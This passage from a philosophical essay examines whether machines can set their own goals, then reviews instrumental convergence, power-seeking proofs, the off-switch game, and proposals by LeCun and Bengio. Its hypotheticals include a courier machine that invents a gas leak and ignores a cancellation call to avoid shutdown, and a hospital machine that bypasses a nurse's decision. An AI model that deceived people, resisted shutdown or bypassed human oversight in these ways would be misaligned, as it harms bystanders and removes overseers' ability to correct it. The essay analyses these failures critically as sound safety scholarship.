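In 2024, the biologist Johannes Jaeger and several colleagues, including the philosopher Denis Walsh and the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke, presented a version of the argument less favorable to machines. They argue that before a system can solve a problem, something must determine which features of the world are relevant. In their view, all organisms, from bacteria to people, can do this, but no algorithm can fully capture how.

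A cook is in a kitchen where a pot is boiling over, the phone is ringing and a child has just come in holding a spider. There are countless other facts about the kitchen, such as the number of tiles on the wall. Before a program can work out what to do, somebody has to decide which of these facts it should represent. A rule could pick out the relevant facts, but somebody would still have to decide which facts the rule should consider.

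Jaeger and colleagues call a well-defined problem a *small world* and say that organisms live in a *large world*, where problems don't come already defined. An organism can turn a vague situation into a definite problem because it has to maintain itself. Sugar, for example, is relevant to a bacterium because the bacterium feeds on it.

Bacteria are an awkward example, though, because a bacterium can detect only substances that affect the receptors it inherited. It resembles a program given a list of relevant features, except that natural selection produced the list. Lineages of bacteria can evolve new receptors, but this happens over generations, not through anything a single bacterium learns.

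Trained networks also seem to pick out relevant features that nobody listed for them. A coding agent investigating why a shop's checkout page fails may find the one relevant line in a log of thousands. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the line is relevant to the shop's owner and not to the agent, which has nothing to lose if the page stays broken. This may be true, but they would still be accepting that the agent found the right line.

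Their claim that no algorithm can capture the process completely also leaves open how closely one could approximate it. A weather model doesn't capture the atmosphere completely, but its forecasts are still useful.

### Selection as an outside judge

These arguments involve two claims. The first, about meaning, is that nothing counts as success or failure *for* a system unless the system keeps itself in existence. The second, about building, is that machines that don't maintain themselves will always lack some of the abilities of organisms. Jonas was mainly interested in meaning, while Jaeger and colleagues make both claims. Freeman was mainly interested in what engineers would have to build, but he didn't think it had to be alive.

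In reply to the claim about meaning, Albus argues that natural selection sets an animal's success criteria from outside, just as designers set a machine's. This account fits the salmon example well, because a salmon that dies after spawning has passed on its genes and so has succeeded by Albus's standard.

Meystel, an engineer, wrote in his e-mails that his robots cared about the survival of themselves, their team, their master and any object assigned to them because he had put these concerns into them. He noted that living creatures are also concerned with the survival of their species, and that nobody knows exactly how this concern got into them. If a robot's goal can't be its own because Meystel put it there, it is unclear why an animal's goal should be its own when evolution put it there.

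Natural selection is what happens when some organisms leave more offspring than others, not an outside judge like an engineer with a checklist. Suppose some molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a bacterium. It would have no ancestors, so selection could not have given it any goals, but without sugar it would starve like any other bacterium. The need for sugar therefore depends on how a bacterium works now, even though selection explains why bacteria with that need exist.

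Albus's reply therefore shows that animals don't choose their ultimate goals, but it doesn't refute the view that those goals come from the way living things maintain themselves. A more direct objection is that things can matter to people without affecting their survival. A dying woman may care a great deal whether a letter reaches her daughter after the funeral. Jonas could reply that only a living being could have come to care about the letter, or about anything else, but he would still need to argue for this, since the example shows only that living people care about more than staying alive.

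Neither objection is relevant to what engineers can build. A machine might be extremely capable even if nothing mattered to it, and having needs of its own might not make it useful.

### Cleverness without a life at stake

B. Chandrasekaran addressed the claim about building in his letter of 16 June 2000. His *separability hypothesis* is that engineers can produce intelligent behavior without first solving the problem of consciousness. He offered it as a good working hypothesis.

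He gave the physicist Roger Penrose as an example of the opposing view, interpreting him as saying that top mathematicians can find certain proofs only because they directly experience the truth of what they are proving. This position is now much harder to defend, because Claude helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's checkers confirmed in November 2026. Someone could save the position by saying that Claude has such experiences too, but then machines would not lack anything the proof required.

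Freeman agreed with Chandrasekaran that consciousness need not be a goal in machine intelligence, and added that the same was true of biological intelligence and intentionality. The separability hypothesis is therefore no objection to Freeman, who wanted machines to have a certain kind of mechanism, not an inner point of view. It is a better answer to anyone who infers from Jonas that a machine can't behave intelligently unless it is concerned for its own being. It doesn't answer Jonas himself, because he could accept that a machine behaves as intelligently as a person and still deny that it has purposes.

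One can also separate intelligence from self-preservation. In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built small wheeled robots, known as tortoises, that moved towards light and could return to a lit hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Each used just two vacuum tubes. In June 2000, Freeman still considered them the best machines of their kind at foraging for fuel. But giving a chess program the ability to recharge itself would not improve its chess.

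The robot tortoises would not have met Jonas's standard, because a tortoise with a flat battery still exists and somebody can charge it. Moss is a better example because it maintains itself. It takes in water and light, repairs damage and dies if it fails, so its existence is at stake in Jonas's sense, but it isn't intelligent. Claude, meanwhile, found a proof without having to keep its own servers running. Self-maintenance is therefore not enough for intelligence, and at least some very demanding intellectual work doesn't require it.

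The claim about building is more plausible for a machine that has to look after itself for years where nobody can repair it. It would need to find energy, notice damage and avoid danger, and it might have to recognize threats its designers hadn't foreseen. But engineers could give it self-preservation as a subgoal of its work, as Meystel did with his robots. For example, a probe can protect its antenna so that it can keep sending data home, without having a metabolism.

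## Limits that designers place on self-set goals

An engineer who lets a probe protect its antenna must also decide how far the probe may go to do so. Designers of any machine that sets its own subgoals face the same decision, because they have given up some control over what it does. The engineers on NIST's advisory board wanted machines to have this freedom and still do their jobs.

Thomas Whalen described an intelligent autonomous machine as one whose actions are unpredictable but still tend to serve its designers' goals. In *The Preliminary Discussions*, he explains that one can refute the claim that a machine is both autonomous and intelligent by predicting all its behavior in advance, which shows that it isn't autonomous, or by showing that its behavior is stupid. He thought users mainly want a machine they can trust. If nobody can specify its behavior in advance, only intelligence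 can make it trustworthy. Without intelligence, it needs a human to monitor it, so it isn't autonomous.

It is difficult to become confident about actions that nobody can predict. A chess program is an easy case, since it can't do anything except try to win. A household robot can do thousands of things, and most of them have nothing to do with its job.

Meystel insisted on prescribing his robot's goals himself. When some people suggested letting robots evolve as a species instead, he replied that nobody could wait a couple of billion years for the result, and that even a 100-year project would have trouble getting funding.

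Definitions of AI agents still differ on whose goals an agent pursues. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven definitions in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. One from 1997 describes an autonomous agent as acting "in pursuit of its own agenda", while one from 1999 describes agents as acting "to meet their design objectives".

NIST's white paper describes two opposite strategies for an autonomous machine. One is to survive by adapting to whatever happens, giving up particular tasks if necessary. The other is to follow its assigned goals even if this destroys the machine. The paper mentions an intuition that a machine that sticks to its assignment is better, but says the intuition is hard to justify. Sometimes the wider situation justifies it, because a vehicle that is destroyed while following orders may save the rest of its squad.

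The white paper suggests comparing the strategies by a higher criterion, such as how much knowledge the machine acquires. A rover on an unstable slope would then stay if it could learn more there before it fell, and leave if it could learn more by surviving. The white paper also considers an arbitrator that chooses between competing goals and remembers its past decisions. If the arbitrator has repeatedly chosen efficiency and the machine has discovered nothing new, the arbitrator can favor discovery next time. These proposals give the machine more freedom, but a designer still has to choose the higher criterion and the arbitrator's rules.

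The board also discussed larger dangers. George Bekey, a roboticist, cited a recent article by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who feared that self-reproducing machines would become uncontrollable. Albus thought such fears were largely unfounded and distracted people from using intelligent machines to end poverty. John Cherniavsky of the National Science Foundation defended Joy for raising the question and said that anyone who expects truly intelligent robots should be concerned about their dangers.

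### How a useful subgoal can defeat its purpose

Suppose the courier firm replaces its driver with a machine whose only goal is to get the recipient's signature by noon. The machine can choose its own subgoals. The town center is crowded for market day, so the machine falsely reports a gas leak there. The police clear the streets, and the parcel arrives at 11:50.

The firm got exactly the delivery it wanted, so this isn't reward hacking. But the firm also wanted many things it had no reason to mention, such as a town where people can shop. If it now forbids false alarms, the machine might block a junction next week to hold back the traffic. The firm left the subgoals open because nobody could list all the right ones in advance, and listing all the wrong ones is impossible for the same reason.

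Suppose the dispatcher phones at half past eleven to cancel the job. If the machine answers, it won't get a signature, so a machine whose only goal is the signature does better by letting the phone ring. It can adopt the goal of avoiding cancellation without being given that goal or having a survival instinct.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will try to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless. He called these tendencies "drives" and argued that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

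Nick Bostrom developed this into the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Together with his orthogonality thesis, this implies that we can guess some of a superintelligent system's subgoals even if we don't know its final goal. For example, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of π has a reason to gather resources and remove threats, because it could use more computers and people might switch it off.

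Alexander Turner and colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They defined power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proved that in many environments keeping one's options open is optimal for most goals.

A small example shows why. A machine can let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or stay on, which lets it reach any of nine others. Its goal ranks only these final states. If we know nothing about the goal, each of the ten states is equally likely to rank highest, so staying on is best for nine goals out of ten. The proof relies on this kind of symmetry. If a goal ranks "off" highest, swapping "off" with any of the other nine states produces a goal that favors staying on.

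This concerns machines that always make the best choice for their goal, which real machines don't. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes two extensions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed in 2022 that a similar tendency holds for a broad class of decision-makers that can be redirected from one goal to another. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if its goal could be any that fits its training.

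Even in theory, the option with more power isn't always the better choice for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which the more powerful option is best for only a third of goals. This can happen if one road leads to a crossroads with access to three towns, while another leads directly to two of them. The crossroads offers more power because the best of three towns is on average better than the best of two. But a traveler who likes one of those two towns best will take the direct road.

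Often one can't say which of two options offers more power. A ship and a printing press, for example, each help with goals for which the other is useless. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that for this reason, the convergence thesis often doesn't help us predict what an agent will do. The thesis is more useful for prediction if future systems get the chance to acquire absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

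### Gallow's objections

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the convergence thesis is mostly false. He distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he writes, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Similarly, predicting what a machine will do requires knowing its other options and what it would give up by choosing each.

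Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. He shows that, given any two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more options the odds can be uneven, and he finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, or allow her more choices later.

The bias towards preserving desires is the easiest to calculate. Suppose that if Sia keeps her desires, she can later choose between two prizes, but if she changes them, she will take the first. Two of the three possible outcomes require her to keep her desires. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping them.

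None of these biases favors survival or resources as such. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can play Russian roulette or take a safe option that ends the game, and each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, and ten of them begin with playing. If she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she will probably play, because playing may lead to more choices even though it may kill her.

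Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues mainly about what an agent can care about. The machine with ten final states cares only about where it ends up, and Gallow objects that a real agent can also care about how it gets there. For instance, Sia might not want to interrupt her calculation of π to take humanity apart for its atoms.

An agent could have such preferences, but designers often build systems that don't. The courier machine's only goal is to get the signature, so it has no preference against ignoring the phone. Gallow's argument is therefore least reassuring about systems with one narrow goal. He also assumes for the sake of argument that a system's desires would be random, although he thinks a system trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task. He concludes that finding out what future systems will want takes empirical work, which seems right.

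*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, challenges even the idea that a rational agent has to preserve its goals. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to pursue the goals it has. Once an agent drops a goal, it doesn't violate this requirement by not pursuing it.

Another objection is that today's AI systems aren't the kind of agent these arguments describe. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that convergence scenarios assume a single optimizer whose one overriding goal determines everything else, whereas a chatbot picks its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of the conversation. But training can move a model closer to such an optimizer. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites an experiment with text games in which language models trained to maximize the game's reward took the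 most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing such behavior whenever someone notices it could teach a system to seek power more discreetly.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) concludes that the argument needs more substantial assumptions about artificial agents, including technical ones about their architecture. If that is correct, designers have some control over whether a system forms these subgoals.

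### A machine that is unsure what people want

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) conjectures that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and that agents that are uncertain about their objective will not, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. Nobody has proved either conjecture, but a simple model shows how uncertainty can help.

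*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles behind the model's approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them ultimately from human behavior. Under this approach, people do not fix the machine's success criterion in advance or let the machine choose its own.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether such a machine would let people switch it off. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act without permission, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can announce what it intends to do and wait for a human to allow the action or switch the machine off.

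Suppose the machine runs a warehouse and is considering whether to rearrange all the shelves overnight. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the manager would be pleased, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that the result would be a disaster for her, worth −20. She knows which it would be. The machine's options have these average values:

- Acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
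- Switching itself off: 0
- Letting her decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does best by asking the manager, even if it isn't obedient. Its goal is whatever is good for her, and her decision gives it information it lacks. If she switches it off, that serves its goal by avoiding a disaster.

More generally, write U for the value of the action to the human. If she always decides correctly, asking beats the best alternative by

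Δ = min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first quantity is the average benefit from going ahead when the action is good, here 0.6 × 10 = 6. The second is the average harm avoided by stopping when the action is bad, here 0.4 × 20 = 8. The smaller is 6. As long as the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad, both quantities are above zero, so it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

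The reason gets weaker as the machine becomes more confident, and then it takes fewer human mistakes to cancel it:

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Let an informed human decide | Error rate above which asking is no longer best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

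The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to err in either direction. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and found the same trade-off. A machine that is certain what people want will accept an off switch only if it thinks they never misuse it. Sometimes we want a machine to reject an off switch. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch.

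The result depends on several other assumptions. The machine has to treat the human's decision as evidence. If it expects the manager to press the switch half the time whatever it proposes, asking is worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. The human must also be its only source of information. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out the answer some other way, and decide for itself. Finally, asking must have no drawbacks of its own. At 99% confidence the gain from asking is only 0.2, so a small delay could outweigh it.

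Designers could make the machine less confident than the evidence warrants, so that it asks more often. But a machine that is uncertain about everything isn't much use, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss of usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to other beliefs and other kinds of human irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* criticizes this extension for modeling an irrational person as someone who seeks the worst outcome for herself, which is not how people are usually irrational.

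*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds a deeper problem. A machine that knows things the human doesn't may do best to avoid shutdown, even when the human is perfectly rational. Suppose a machine on a hospital ward can give a patient a tablet. The nurse knows whether the patient has eaten, and the machine knows which of two brands it has loaded. After a meal, either brand is worth +10. On an empty stomach, brand A is worth +1 and brand B is worth −20. All four combinations are equally likely, and the machine can only ask the nurse whether to go ahead.

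If the machine always asks, the nurse refuses whenever the patient hasn't eaten, because the average value of going ahead is then −9.5, and the average result is 5. If the machine gives brand A without asking and asks only about brand B, the average rises to 5.25. It bypasses the nurse because she would refuse without knowing the brand. The machine could also get 5.25 by telling her the brand and asking every time, so better communication solves the problem in this case. But the paper shows that limited communication can sometimes make a machine defer less than it would with no communication.

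All these models assume that the machine already wants what people want, and they don't show how to build that in. Still, they offer a plausible way to make a vague goal more specific. A gardener who is unsure what her client means by "nice" has a reason to phone before digging up the lawn. The hotel's climate system also learned what people wanted, but it treated every touch of the controls as a penalty, so a clever enough version would have a reason to hide them. It would have a reason to keep them within reach if it treated each touch as information about the guest.

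### Fixed costs, no goals, and written guidance

The AI researcher Yann LeCun would let a machine learn its subgoals but not its basic criteria. His proposal in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) includes a cost module with two parts. One part measures the machine's present discomfort by standards that designers build in and learning cannot change. The other learns to predict future discomfort. The machine looks for plans that keep total discomfort low, and its higher levels set conditions for the lower levels to achieve.

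Such a machine would meet Freeman's demand for self-set subgoals but not his demand for self-designed criteria. It resembles the machine Albus described in 1991, except that it learns much more. Because the basic costs are fixed, the machine can't declare itself a success by lowering its standards, but it also can't correct a cost that its designers got wrong. A courier machine of this kind would still report the gas leak unless someone had built in a cost for false alarms or frightened shoppers. LeCun has since proposed adding such costs as guardrails, but designers would then again have to list everything that matters.

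The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would rather build a highly capable system with no goals of its own, not even about what happens after it answers a question. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues call it Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes theories that could explain the available data, and another uses them to answer questions with probabilities rather than a confident yes or no.

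People could also use Scientist AI to supervise an ordinary agent. If the agent proposed to report a gas leak, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that this would cause serious harm, and the software would block the action if the estimate were above a set limit. People would still have to define harm and choose the limit. They could also turn the system into something like an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would work best and then carrying out that action.

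Bengio's Scientist AI proposal directly challenges the claim that a highly capable system has to set its own subgoals. If it worked, Scientist AI would be very capable without pursuing any goals. But explaining a disease requires deciding which possibilities to examine first, and it is unclear whether a system could do this well without in effect setting subgoals. Nobody has yet built a version capable enough to settle the question.

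OpenAI relies partly on written guidance in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The versions published in 2025 center on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions, which outrank a user's. Within that order, models should consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

Someone might ask an agent to free up space on her laptop by deleting old videos, and the agent might find the only copy of her wedding video among them. The instruction covers that video, but she almost certainly doesn't want to lose it. An agent that treats the instruction as strong evidence of what she wants, rather than as the goal itself, has a reason to ask her first. This is close to the idea behind the off-switch game, but the game derives the machine's behavior from an objective the machine is assumed to have, while the Model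 Spec describes behavior that OpenAI then has to produce by training.

Under the chain of command, OpenAI sets the outer limits, but a model that has to consider intent still has some room to work out what counts as a good answer.

Training doesn't always produce the behavior a developer wants. A model can go beyond its authorized tasks because it misunderstands what people have allowed, or because it understands the limits but exceeding them helps it finish the job. Clearer instructions can prevent a misunderstanding, but they would do little for a model like the courier machine, which knows that the dispatcher wants it to answer the phone.
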